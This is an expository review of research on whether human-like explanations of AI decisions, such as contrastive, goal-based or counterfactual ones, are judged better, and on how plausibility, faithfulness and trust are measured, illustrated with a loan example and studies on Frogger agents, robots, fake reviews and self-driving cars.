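# Whether people judge human-like AI explanations better, and what that does to trust

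## Human explanatory norms and how AI explanations are judged

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the branch of computer science that tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. Researchers build systems simple enough to follow, and they also produce explanations, which can be sentences, pictures or lists of numbers that accompany a decision and give a reason for it. Much of this work is done in the hope that people who understand a system will also trust it.

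Psychologists and philosophers had studied how people explain things to each other long before anyone wanted explanations from software. The computer scientist Tim Miller brought their work to explainable AI (XAI) in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review that started from more than 250 publications. He argued that most builders of explainable systems relied on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation, and that experts on a system are badly placed to judge what helps a layperson. He drew four findings from the literature: explanations are contrastive, they are selective, they are social, and they cite causes rather than probabilities. Each is an explanatory norm, something people regularly expect of a good explanation. Miller proposed that AI systems would do better by following the same norms, but this still needs testing because nearly all of the evidence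 comes from people explaining things to people.

A hypothetical bank scores loan applications by points. It adds two points for every £1,000 of yearly income and three for every year in the current job, then subtracts one for every £1,000 of debt and ten for every recently missed payment. It lends to applicants who score at least 80. One applicant earns £30,000, has been in her job for four years, owes £12,000 and has recently missed one payment. Her score is 60 + 12 − 12 − 10 = 50, so the bank turns her down, and she asks why.

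### What people expect of an explanation

The loan applicant had presumably expected to be approved. People mostly ask for explanations of things that surprise them, and what they expected instead shapes the question. "Why P?" is usually short for "Why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened and Q is the alternative. The philosopher Peter Lipton called these the fact and the foil. In Miller's example, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if it is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that just as well. For the loan applicant, the foil might be getting the loan, getting a smaller one, or being treated the same as her sister, who has the same income and got her loan.

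A contrastive explanation gives only what separates the fact (P) from the foil (Q). Under Lipton's Difference Condition, the explainer cites a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Miller applied this rule to image recognition in *Contrastive Explanation* (2018). If someone asks why a program labelled a bird a crow instead of a magpie, the explanation should cite the magpie's white colouring, not the beak and feathers, which both birds have. The explainer therefore doesn't need to know every cause. But people seldom state the foil. Lipton showed that the obvious default, reading "Why P?" as "Why P rather than not-P?", would again require listing all the causes of P.

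Some philosophers think the claim goes too far. Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber hold that a plain why-question, of the kind people ask out of curiosity, need not have a hidden foil. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) also reports David-Hillel Ruben's objection that older theories of explanation could handle contrast without a new one. Neither objection matters much in the applicant's case, because she is surprised and the contrastive account is strongest for questions prompted by surprise.

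The second norm is selectivity, which people need because every event has many causes. The psychologist Denis Hilton charted a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car accident and found more than 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant. People asked to explain such an event name one or two. They tend to choose abnormal causes. For example, they say the Challenger space shuttle exploded "because of faulty seals" and don't mention the oxygen in the atmosphere, though the explosion needed both. They also tend to choose deliberate acts over accidents, and one cause that explains several effects over several separate causes. Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall told people about Cheryl, who had gained weight and felt tired and sick, and found that they preferred "she is pregnant" to a combination of three separate causes.

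Miller calls this selection biased, as the loan example shows. All four lines of the points sheet went into the score of 50. If most of the bank's customers carry some debt and have missed a payment, only the applicant's income will stand out. A person explaining the refusal will then probably mention just the income, even though the debt also took 12 points off the score.

Miller accepts that a good explanation should be true or at least likely, but he argues that a statistic alone does not satisfy people who want a cause. A student who asks why she got 50% in an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most students got about 50%, and a loan applicant is unlikely to be satisfied to hear that the bank turns down most people with her score. A statistic is a better explanation when it comes with a cause (for example, that people new to a job lose it more often), but a bank that has found only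 the correlation may not know the cause.

People also give likelihood less weight than one might hope when choosing between explanations, and can prefer a simpler explanation that is less likely to be true. Tania Lombrozo described a patient whose symptoms could come from one disease or from separate diseases occurring together, and people favoured the single disease. When she supplied frequencies that made the combination more probable, they still favoured the single disease, though less strongly, and chose the combination only when it was a good deal more probable.

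The social norm comes from Hilton's view that explaining is a form of conversation. Hilton distinguished finding a cause from conveying it to a particular listener, and applied the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative talk to the latter. Under these rules, speakers should say what they believe to be true, say as much as the listener needs and no more, keep to what is relevant, and be clear. Ben Slugoski and colleagues tested the idea with a police report about George, who had assaulted someone after a school fight. They asked participants to explain the assault to a partner, telling some that the partner already knew about George himself and others that the partner knew about the circumstances of the fight. Participants picked causes they thought the partner had not heard of. Theories of common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that two parties share and can build on, develop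 the same idea.

Saying too much can also make an explanation less effective. Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. When they added irrelevant facts about the student, the predictions moved towards the middle. In a follow-up, Tetlock and colleagues told participants that the facts had been picked at random, and the effect went away. People apparently assume that a speaker has a reason for mentioning something. A bank that sends the applicant everything it has on file may therefore weaken the part that matters.

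### Explaining behaviour by beliefs and goals

People also readily explain and predict behaviour by attributing beliefs and goals, a habit the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. He contrasted it with the physical and design stances. From the physical stance, the bank's computer is circuits and currents. From the design stance, it adds up points because its makers built it to. From the intentional stance, it believes that the applicant will not repay and wants to avoid the loss. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed viewers a film of two triangles and a circle moving about a screen, and the viewers described the shapes as having intentions, emotions and personalities.

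Bertram Malle found that people explain deliberate acts by reasons, meaning the beliefs and desires behind the act, and unintended behaviour by causes. For example, they ask for someone's "reasons" for choosing a book but for the "causes" of a fall. People usually prefer to explain a successful action by its goal. Participants in a study by John Leddo and colleagues thought "Fred was hungry" a more likely reason for his going to a restaurant than "Fred had money in his pocket". This preference weakens when an action fails. John McClure and Hilton found that people then give more weight to the missing precondition, such as Fred having no money.

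Explaining something by its goal or purpose is teleological, while explaining it by preceding causes is mechanistic. For example, if someone asks why a pen contains ink, "because pens are for writing" and "because somebody filled it" are both correct answers. A teleological explanation does not require the object to have a mind, because the purpose can belong to whoever designed it.

Maartje de Graaf and Malle argue that because people give artificial agents human traits, they will expect such agents to explain themselves in human terms, and Miller agrees. The prediction is reasonable, but Heider and Simmel's viewers only described what they saw. Nobody asked them whether wants and beliefs would be a good explanation of a program's decision to refuse them money.

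### One refusal, five explanations

The bank could answer the applicant in at least five ways, and all five fit the same points sheet.

| Kind of explanation | What the bank could write | Norms it meets |
|---|---|---|
| Full list of feature weights | Income +60, years in job +12, debt −12, missed payment −10. Total 50, pass mark 80. | Gives causes. No selection, no foil, no regard for what she knows |
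| Mechanistic | Our system added up the points for your income, job, debts and payments. The total fell below the pass mark, so it returned a refusal. | Gives causes, in order. Little selection, no foil |
| Teleological | We turned you down to avoid lending to people who may be unable to repay. | Names a goal, and is brief. No foil beyond "lending to you" |
| Counterfactual | If you had earned £45,000, we would have lent you the money. | Selects one cause. Implies the foil "getting the loan" |
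| Contrastive | Your sister got her loan because she has been in her job for 14 years. You have been in yours for four. | Selects the one difference, answers her stated foil and leaves out what the sisters share |

The list of weights is close to what much XAI software produces. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that recommends changing a drug dose and displays "age +0.12, blood pressure −0.08, kidney function +0.15". These figures are SHAP values, which assign each input a share of the output. Meske and colleagues argue that a practitioner wants to know why the change makes clinical sense, which the figures don't show.

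The teleological sentence is the easiest to understand and probably the least useful to the applicant. It would fit every refusal the bank has ever issued, and it describes the bank's goal, while the points sheet contains no goal.

The counterfactual comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which uses the example of a refused loan with these same two incomes. In the invented bank, the extra £15,000 adds 30 points, which is enough for approval. Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a statement of this form: the system returned score p because certain variables had certain values, and if those values had been different, with everything else constant, it would have returned score p′. Ideally the altered values describe the "closest possible world", the smallest change that alters the outcome. They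 wanted an explanation to help a person understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time, without explaining the system's internal logic.

However, a system usually allows many counterfactuals, and somebody has to choose which to present. For example, ten more years in the job would also give the applicant 30 points. Wachter and colleagues note that the smallest change is not always the most helpful, and that it matters whether the person can change the variable.

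The sister's case shows how counterfactual and contrastive explanations differ. She has the same income, debt and missed payment as the applicant, but her 14 years in her job bring her to exactly 80 points. The applicant's income can't explain the difference between their scores, because they have the same income, but the counterfactual about income is still true.

Many authors do not distinguish between "contrastive" and "counterfactual". The title of *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) treats the terms as one, and *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) classes counterfactuals as a type of contrastive explanation. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) separates "Why x and not y?" from "What if?". Miller complained in *Contrastive Explanation* that most systems built to answer why-not questions are counterfactual only and never use the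 difference between fact and foil, but in the same paper he described Wachter and colleagues' proposal as contrastive. The terms are easy to confuse partly because both involve something that did not happen. In a counterfactual, the imagined change is to a cause (a higher income), while a foil is an imagined outcome (a loan). When an experiment claims to test contrastive explanations, it helps to check which kind the participants read.

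### Convincing and accurate explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper on language-processing systems, defines two properties of explanations that are easy to confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a person. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the system's output.

With the points sheet, anyone can check whether an explanation is faithful by redoing the sum. Suppose the bank replaces the sheet with a neural network trained on past loans, and the applicant's postcode tips the decision against her. A second program, trained on letters written by human loan officers, generates the reply "Your income is too low." She believes it because it is short, gives a cause, and fits what she knows about her modest income. The explanation is plausible but unfaithful, because the network would still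 have refused her if she had earned £45,000 and had the same postcode. Jacovi and Goldberg describe this kind of text generator, which learns from human-written explanations, and point out that nothing in it guarantees faithfulness. The letter is a post-hoc explanation, meaning one produced after the answer to justify or account for it.

A faithful explanation can also seem implausible. Suppose the network rejected a loan application because it had learned that people who type their names in capital letters repay less often. If the bank tells the applicant this, the explanation is faithful, but the applicant will quite likely take it for a mistake or a joke.

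Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that does not match the program's reasoning. They think this may be the worst case, since the judge would act on the explanation. They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so it should be judged on whether it is faithful enough for its purpose. The counterfactual about the £45,000, for example, accurately describes how the points sheet's output depends on income but leaves out everything else. There is no agreement on whether an explanation should be faithful or convincing when it cannot be both.

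### Trust and how to measure it

In his review, Miller equates explainability with how well an observer can understand the cause of a decision. Perceived explainability is the user's own estimate of this. The applicant who received the false letter about her income might rate the bank's system as highly explainable.

Trust is a person's stated belief that they can depend on a system, and reliance is acting on its output. A loan applicant has little to rely on, but the bank's loan officer, who can overrule the system, relies on it every time she accepts its recommendation. She may call the system unreliable and still accept every recommendation because the queue is long. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) argues that researchers who measure one of the two and write about the other misunderstand their results.

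Miller points out in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) that an explanation of a poor system ought to lower trust, so more trust is not better in itself. The goal is calibrated trust, which means that users trust the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Users can fail at this by accepting bad recommendations or by overruling good ones.

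Of the three main ways researchers study how people judge AI explanations, the rating scale is the cheapest. Participants read an explanation and mark how far they agree with statements about it or about the system. The trust questionnaire by Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues, which many later ones draw on, has 12 such statements. Ratings measure what people think of an explanation, which matters because people won't use a system they dislike. They don't measure whether people would act on a good opinion or whether that opinion is deserved. They are also doubtful evidence of understanding. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood things such as zippers and helicopters, and the ratings fell after participants tried to write out how the things work.

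Researchers can also record which outputs people accept when some are right and some are wrong. Miller sets conditions for doing this well: a task with a measurable result, something for participants to lose, a real choice about whether to rely on the machine, and levels of trustworthiness that the experimenter controls. One useful measure is false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, but it depends on the system's accuracy as well as the user's judgement. If the bank's system is right in 80 cases out of 100, an officer who accepts everything has a false trust of 20%. With a system that is right in 95 cases, her false trust drops to 5%, though her judgement has not improved. Researchers therefore also need to know how often the system was right and how many of its right answers she rejected.

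Even when explanations help users make better decisions, that does not show the explanations were true. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that "explains" its answers by highlighting parts of a text. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to accept the answers that came with highlighted words. Their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the program reached its answers.

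The third way is to show people new applications, with or without explanations, and ask them to predict what the system will do with each. Jacovi and Goldberg call a version of this "forward simulation". It tests understanding better than ratings do, but people can predict well for the wrong reasons. If poor postcodes and low incomes mostly go together, someone who believes the false letter about income will guess right most of the time and be wrong only about the well-paid applicant from the poor postcode. Researchers also can't tell from a correct guess whether the participant would trust the system with a decision.

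None of the three assesses faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in that test, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the system would not have needed the explanation. The test has to be run on the system, by changing the postcode, keeping the income the same, and checking whether the decision changes.

### Four questions for each case

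An experiment on human-like explanations can therefore succeed in one respect and fail in another, and there are four things to ask of it.

1. Does matching the norm raise ratings? A fair comparison keeps the information the same and changes only its form. Otherwise people may prefer the explanation by goals merely because it is shorter, or because it contains something they did not know.
2. Do higher ratings bring trust? The loan officer can find an explanation clear and agreeable and conclude from it that the system is no good.
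3. Is the trust calibrated? Only a study that includes wrong outputs can answer this. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) lists the belief that explanations calibrate trust among the field's false assumptions, so a yes needs evidence.
4. Is the explanation faithful? Miller's review already contains the reason for asking. Where the aim of an explanation is to win trust, he observed, a less likely but more convincing one may serve the explainer better, while the person who asked wanted to understand the decision.

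## A game-playing agent that explains itself as a human player would

In the arcade game *Frogger*, the player steers a frog across a busy road and then over a river, jumping from one floating log to the next. A program can learn the game by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. In one simple method, tabular Q-learning, the program keeps a table with a number, called a Q-value, for every move in every situation. The Q-value is the program's estimate of how much reward will follow that move. When playing, it looks up its situation and makes the move with the highest Q-value. If the values are 3.1 for up, 2.4 for right and −5 for left, the frog goes up.

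A faithful explanation of that move is that 3.1 is more than 2.4, but few people would find that satisfying. In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) instead had the agent give a "rationale", an explanation in the words a human player might have used after making the same move.

### From the players' remarks to the agent's

To collect explanations from people, the researchers first recruited 60 players online for a modified *Frogger*. The game paused for ten seconds after each move and switched on the microphone so that the player could explain the move. Software transcribed the speech. Players could correct the text during the game, and afterwards they stepped through a replay and edited it again. A session took about 36 minutes, and together the players explained more than 2,000 moves.

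Ehsan and colleagues then trained a neural network of a kind common in machine translation to turn game states and moves into players' remarks. One half of the network, the encoder, read a sequence of symbols representing each square of the board, the frog's position, its latest move and the lives it had left. The other half, the decoder, wrote the remark as a sequence of words. After training, the network could take any board and any move and produce a sentence such as "I had to move back so that I do not fall off."

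The network takes the board and the move and predicts what a person would have said, without using the agent's Q-values. Two agents with completely different Q-values would therefore get the same remark if they made the same move on the same board. Some of the generated remarks contain "laws" instead of "logs", presumably because the software transcribed a few players incorrectly and the network reproduced the mistake.

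Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that rationales do not necessarily reveal how the agent decided, and that they gave up accuracy for speed and for language a non-expert can follow. They defend this choice by pointing out that people also communicate well by giving plausible motives, even when they have no conscious access to what happened in their brains. That is true, but a person who gives a motive is explaining their own action, while the agent's explanation comes from a second program that had no part in choosing the move.

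They also claim that rationales still give some insight into the agent's decisions. This is reasonable for good moves. If the frog steps away from a car, the move probably has a high Q-value because staying put led to collisions in training, and a human would mention the car as well. But a bad or odd move may come from a quirk in the Q-table. The network will give a sensible human reason for that move too, although this is when the user most needs to know about the quirk.

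### What the *Frogger* ratings measured

The researchers built two versions of the network. The "focused-view" version received only the 7 × 7 squares around the frog, about as much as their agent needed to play well. The "complete-view" version received the whole board, but each square had a 20% chance of being replaced by a dummy value, to keep the network from learning coincidental patterns. The focused-view remarks tended to be short and about the next step, while the complete-view ones tended to be longer and were more often about what was coming.

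In the first user study, 128 people in two equal groups watched five short videos, each showing one move with three remarks beside it. One remark came from the network (focused-view for one group, complete-view for the other). Another was the human remark that three researchers had agreed was best for that move. The third was picked at random from the players' collection. Participants rated each remark on five-point scales for whether it made them confident in the character's ability, looked as if a human had made it, adequately justified the move, and helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did.

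Both kinds of generated remark scored higher than the random ones on all four measures. The coefficient for this comparison in the statistical model was 1.90, which is large for a five-point scale. The best human remarks scored higher than the generated ones. The complete-view remarks scored higher than the focused-view ones, and people who saw the complete-view remarks rated the human remarks lower than the other group did. As Ehsan and colleagues suggest, participants were therefore probably rating the remarks against each other.

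A random remark is easy to beat, as the researchers also acknowledge, since it might be about a log while the frog is standing in traffic. Beating it does show that the network had learned to produce sentences that fit the scene, which was not certain with only 2,000 examples. But the random remark also came from a human player. All three remarks on the screen were human in style and differed mostly in how well they suited the move, so the experiment can't show that people prefer human-like explanations to other kinds. Testing that would have required a different kind of explanation for comparison, such as a display of Q-values or a bare description like "car on the left, moved right".

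Ehsan and colleagues took the five moves in the videos from human players and fed them to the network. When a participant agreed that a remark helped them understand why "the agent" behaved as it did, the remark was therefore explaining a person's behaviour. So the ratings are evidence that the remarks were plausible, but they can't be evidence that anyone understood a Q-learning program. The participants' comments fit this reading. One judged the remarks by asking, "Are these the same reasons I would [give] for this action?"

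A second study showed 65 new participants the focused-view and complete-view remarks side by side. When asked which made them more confident in the agent, 48 chose the complete view and 15 chose the focused view. When asked to imagine a companion robot, they preferred the complete view by 46 to 17 if the robot had made a mistake and by 45 to 18 if it had done something unexpected. Most liked the detail and the signs of planning. One participant had more confidence in the complete-view agent because "it thinks about future steps". Another wanted such remarks from a robot that had failed, to help find and fix the faulty step in its reasoning.

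Both participants inferred how the agent thought from a sentence that had no connection to how it chose its moves. A Q-learning agent's stored values reflect rewards that came later in its training games, but during play it only looks up and compares those values, without planning. An agent that sees only the squares around it can't have moved because of a log at the far edge of the board, though the complete-view network can mention that log. The participant who hoped to repair the reasoning would have been editing the program that writes the explanations, not the one that chooses the moves. People preferred explanations that drew on more of the board, including parts an agent with the narrower view would never have seen.

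### Reasons, announcements and numbers

Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021) made the comparison missing from the *Frogger* study in a follow-up, *The Who in Explainable AI*. They asked participants to imagine that they were stranded on another planet and had to rely on robots to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. The participants watched each of three robots succeed in one video and fail in another. All three ran on the same Q-learning agent and made identical moves.

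The three robots differed only in how they explained their moves. One gave reasons, such as needing to "wait patiently for a break between the boulders", which the researchers generated much as they had for *Frogger*. Another only announced its action ("I will stand still"). The third displayed the agent's five Q-values for the current situation, unlabelled and to many decimal places, such as 1.32998974. Participants ranked the robots on five dimensions, including how willing they would be to give each robot another chance after it failed.

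Ninety-six of the participants were undergraduates on an AI course. The other 83 came from an online panel, and the researchers had screened out anyone with knowledge of AI or programming. In the table, "level" means the test found no reliable difference.

| Ranked on | AI students | People without an AI background |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Reasons first; announcements and numbers level | Reasons and announcements level; numbers last |
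| Understandability | Reasons, then announcements, then numbers | Reasons and announcements level; numbers last |
| Intelligence | Reasons, then numbers, then announcements | All level |
| Friendliness | Reasons, then announcements, then numbers | Reasons, then announcements, then numbers |
| Second chance | Reasons first; announcements and numbers level | Reasons and announcements level; numbers last |

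Across all participants and dimensions, the robot that gave reasons did best, with odds of a higher rank 5.5 times those of the announcing robot. But among people without an AI background (right-hand column), who are closer to the ordinary user, giving a reason reliably beat a bare announcement only on friendliness. With 83 people, the test could easily have missed a modest difference. Several of them found the announcements useful because they could check the words against the video. One was glad that the robot did not say it had gone right when it had gone down.

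The robots had the same ability, so participants had no grounds for more confidence in one than in another. Ehsan and colleagues allowed no ties in the rankings, so a participant who thought the robots equally capable could not record that. The rankings may therefore overstate the misplaced confidence. The written comments are better evidence, because people volunteered what had impressed them.

The numbers impressed many of the AI students. As a group, they found the number-displaying robot harder to understand than the announcing one but still ranked it as more intelligent. One wrote that maths had "an aura of intelligence". Others expected the figures to help them debug the robot, although Q-values show only which move the agent rates highest, not how it arrived at that rating. A few students worked out that the robot always took the action with the highest value. People without an AI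 background had a similar respect for the robot, but for a different reason. One explained, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent." Ehsan and colleagues call this unwarranted faith in numbers.

Of the three displays, only the Q-values came from the agent's decision process, and even these faithful numbers led people to give the robot credit it didn't deserve. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), which builds on the same experiment, stresses that the researchers had shown the Q-values in good faith. A company that wanted to mislead people could show invented numbers and expect people to respect them just as much.

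In the 2021 version of the robot study, published in final form in 2024 as *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan and colleagues also report that both groups valued human-likeness but had different requirements for it. Participants in the earlier *Frogger* study had also disagreed about what seemed human. Some took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human author, while others thought that only a human could write without errors. They also disagreed about whether careful planning seemed human or machine-like. Designers who want "human-like" explanations therefore have to decide whose idea of human-likeness to follow.

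### Fake reviews and highlighted words

By 2026, researchers could ask a language model for human-sounding reasons instead of recording 60 players. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, used one to explain why a system had marked a product review as genuine or fake. They first interviewed ten people, who thought aloud while judging reviews. The interviewees trusted short, plain reviews that mentioned good and bad points, and distrusted contradictions, excessive detail and repeated urging to buy.

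Naveed and colleagues put these cues into a prompt for ChatGPT. The model classified a review, then named the cues it had found and the impression each would make on a reader. A second prompt turned this into a "convincing, trustworthy explanation in simple language" for a shopper. For comparison, they used a separate classifier, applied a standard technique to find the words that contributed most to its output, and coloured those words green or red.

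One of the reviews praised a toy. The narrative explanation listed four reasons for calling the review fake. The first was that the reviewer had bought the toy both as a Christmas present for a daughter and as a birthday present for a son. The other explanation was the text of the review with some of its words coloured.

The researchers showed 166 people six reviews, each with both explanations, and asked them to compare the two on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (narrative much better). On average, participants preferred the narratives on every measure. The average ratings were 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.31 for understandability, 1.22 for trust, 1.20 for help with the decision and 1.04 for persuasiveness. The preference was weakest for mental effort, at 0.83.

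Participants said the narratives were easy to read and gave them a reason, whereas the coloured words seemed arbitrary. One wrote of the highlighting, "I cannot understand what it means." A few liked the highlighting for its speed, and some found the narratives too long or repetitive, while several wanted both together.

The preference is clear, but the separate scores aren't separate findings. Satisfaction and understandability correlated at 0.99, and trust and decision support at 0.96. People seem to have formed one overall opinion and recorded it on each scale, so the trust score may mostly reflect how much they liked the explanations. Naveed and colleagues treat differences between the scales as provisional.

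The study also can't show whether participants' trust was calibrated, because ChatGPT had classified all six reviews correctly and participants never saw a convincing explanation of a wrong answer. Nor did it test whether the explanations were faithful. ChatGPT was instructed to reason in the terms the interviewees had used, but nothing ensured that those cues had produced its verdict. One advantage of the narratives over the *Frogger* remarks is that readers can check them against the review. The review does mention both the daughter and the son, though that doesn't show how the model used those details.

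In at least one case, checking the explanation would have revealed a mistake. Participants had to imagine choosing an e-book, and the review was a garbled plot summary that kept repeating "They are in the bar". The narrative gave the correct verdict and rightly cited the repetition. But it also included the criticism that the review didn't mention the Kindle's screen or battery, which is irrelevant to a review of a novel. The published averages pool all six reviews, so they don't show whether anyone rated this explanation lower because of the mistake.

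### Wording or information

The fake-review scores don't establish that people like explanations in human language, because the narratives also contained more information. Colouring can mark "daughter" and "son", but it can't show that the two sentences contradict each other or why that is suspicious. The two explanations also came from different classifiers and differed in length and layout. Naveed and colleagues say they never meant to compare equivalent explanations. They argue that single words make poor evidence in this task because genuine and fake reviews share most of their vocabulary, and they wanted to know which explanation served shoppers better. That is a sensible question for a web shop, but answering it doesn't show what effect the wording had.

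The earlier experiments offer some evidence that detail matters when the style stays much the same. Both kinds of *Frogger* remark were in the first person and in everyday language, and people strongly preferred the more detailed kind, even though the detail was about plans the agent never made.

Comparing the announcing robot with the Q-value display comes closer to a test of wording. Announcements such as "I will stand still" only repeated what the video showed. The Q-values contained information, but hardly anyone could use it without labels, so neither display was very informative to people with no AI background. That group still ranked the announcements above the numbers on everything except intelligence. Plain language seems to have some appeal of its own, at least compared with unexplained numbers. AI students ranked the announcements higher only on understandability and friendliness.

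One participant in the fake-review study suggested adding "a short note next to the highlights saying why they are relevant", which would make a fairer comparison with the narratives. In the toy review, the two presents would be highlighted with "contradiction" written beside them. If both versions gave the same reasons and people still preferred the full paragraph, they would be preferring its wording.

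## Explaining a self-driving car by its goals or by its causes

A self-driving car turns right and stops for two people at a crossing. A teleological explanation is that the car wanted to let them cross. A mechanistic explanation is that there were people at the crossing, and a counterfactual one is that the car would have driven on if the crossing had been empty. All three are in ordinary language, so comparing them avoids one weakness of the fake-review study, which compared full sentences with coloured words.

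Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues asked one group of people to write explanations of self-driving cars' behavior and another group to rate those explanations (*People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, 2025).

### What people wrote about the blue car

The researchers made 14 animated films, each 5 to 15 seconds long, that show a blue car in traffic from above. In one, the car brakes sharply when a ball rolls into the road. In another, it slows for a tight bend. In the first study, 54 people each watched seven films, learned where the blue car was going, and answered four questions about each film in their own words. One question asked only for a description. The table shows the other three questions, with answers about the car at the corner and the average score out of 5 that each answer later received.

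| Kind | Question to the writers | A short answer | A highly rated answer, in summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleological | Explain why the car chose these actions "over different actions to reach its goal" | "It just followed the directions." (2.06) | To obey traffic laws and keep the pedestrians safe (4.8) |
| Mechanistic | "Explain how the blue car was influenced in the scenario to take these actions" | "It was influenced a bit by the zebra crossing." (2) | Two pedestrians were waiting, and the turn was sharp enough to require slowing down (4.78) |
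| Counterfactual | "Describe changes to the scenario so that the blue vehicle takes different actions" | "The car could have just kept going maybe hitting the people walking." (2.13) | With no pedestrians, the car could have sped up at once (4.33) |

Writers often didn't keep to the kind of explanation they were asked for. Going by the later ratings, 73% of the 986 answers to these three questions mixed at least two kinds. Even among the plain descriptions, 38% contained phrases such as "wait to" or "in order to". Gyevnar and colleagues take this as a sign that people naturally adopt the intentional stance towards a car. That may be so, but the most common of these phrases was "wait to", which also simply describes what the film showed, a car waiting for pedestrians to cross.

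The counterfactual question differs from the other two, which are about why or how the car came to act as it did. It instead required writers to change the scene so that the car would act differently, and told them that the new actions need not be good ones. Some writers could not think of any change that would have this effect, especially for the film with the tight bend. The raters then judged every answer as an "explanation of why the self-driving car behaved as it did", although the writers of the counterfactuals had not been trying to explain that. In the teleological question, the phrase "over different actions" can be read as a request for a contrast as well as a goal.

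The researchers also point out that a counterfactual can change either the cause or the car's action. "If the pedestrians were not crossing, the car would not have stopped" changes the cause. "If the car had not stopped, it would have run over the pedestrians" changes the action, and so gives the car's reason for stopping. They asked for changes to the scene, so the study provides little evidence about how people would rate counterfactuals that name the accident the car avoided.

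### How much the kind of explanation mattered

In the second study, 382 new participants first learned about the different kinds of explanation. Each then watched one film and rated 13 of the answers written about it, so every answer had five to seven raters. They indicated how much they agreed that an answer was satisfying, complete and detailed enough. The three ratings were correlated, and the researchers averaged them into a single quality score.

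Answers to the mechanistic and teleological questions scored higher than those to the counterfactual one. The coefficients were .10 and .09, with 95% intervals of .05 to .14 and .05 to .13, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The difference also held when the researchers controlled for answer length and complexity.

But the difference is small. If the coefficients are in points on the five-point scale, a counterfactual that scored 3.5 would have scored about 3.6 as a mechanistic explanation. Gyevnar and colleagues don't state the unit, and if the coefficients are standardised, the gap would be between a tenth and a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread). Either way, if you picked one teleological and one counterfactual answer at random, the teleological one would have the higher rating roughly 53 to 56 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

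Scores depended on more than the type of explanation. The two teleological answers in the table are about the same film and answer the same question, but they scored 2.74 points apart. These examples are near the ends of the range, but longer answers did generally score higher. Length helped the teleological and mechanistic answers more than the counterfactual ones, which were the longest on average, at about 25 words, and still scored lowest. For a designer, a careful counterfactual is probably a better choice than a careless explanation by goals.

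### Whether goals were what people liked

Raters also marked how much each answer was about the car's goals, desires or intentions, about other road users, and about the road layout or traffic laws. The mark for goals was the best predictor of quality. To check this, the researchers removed one feature at a time from their statistical model and compared the fit using AIC, where lower is better. AIC was 14,262 without goals, 14,139 without road layout and laws, and 14,108 without other road users. The mark for goals was also the best predictor of the trust rating.

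On this basis, Gyevnar and colleagues conclude that people like explanations by goals best, at least for self-driving cars. The randomised part of their experiment doesn't show that, since asking writers for goals produced no better answers than asking them for causes (.09 against .10).

The evidence for goals over causes therefore comes from the raters' own marks, and the same person rated each answer for both goals and quality. Someone who likes an answer may mark it higher on every measure. One way to check would be to compare some raters' marks for goals with other raters' quality scores. The researchers have published all the answers and ratings as a dataset called Human Explanations for Autonomous Driving Decisions (HEADD), so anyone could try this.

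Many of the mechanistic answers also mentioned goals, which would narrow any gap between the two kinds of explanation. Answers to the teleological question mentioned other road users less often, though raters valued that information too. So mentioning a goal may improve an explanation, but asking writers about goals may lead them to leave out other road users. An explanation can include both, as in "It stopped to let two people cross."

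### Trust, human drivers and the missing driving system

The effect on the trust rating was smaller still. Both the mechanistic and the teleological questions had a coefficient of about .04 relative to the counterfactual one. The interval was .01 to .08 for the mechanistic question and −.01 to .09, which includes zero, for the teleological one.

For the trust item, raters said how far they agreed that the explanation "lets me judge when I should trust and not trust the self-driving car". A rater could agree strongly and still not trust the car, for example if the explanation revealed that the car had noticed the pedestrians only at the last moment. The item comes closer to calibrated trust than most questionnaires do, but it measures whether people feel able to judge. Nobody had to decide whether to rely on the car, so the study can't show whether they would have judged well.

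Gyevnar and colleagues also tested whether people accept explanations that cite goals as readily for a machine as for a human driver. They told half of the writers that the blue car was self-driving and called it only a "car" for the rest. The wording made no detectable difference to the quality scores or to how much the answers seemed to be about goals, and the researchers concluded that there is no penalty for explaining a machine by its goals. However, all the raters saw the car described as self-driving, so the result shows that people write about the two kinds of driver in much the same way. To find out whether people also judge the explanations differently, the researchers would have had to tell some of the raters that a human was driving.

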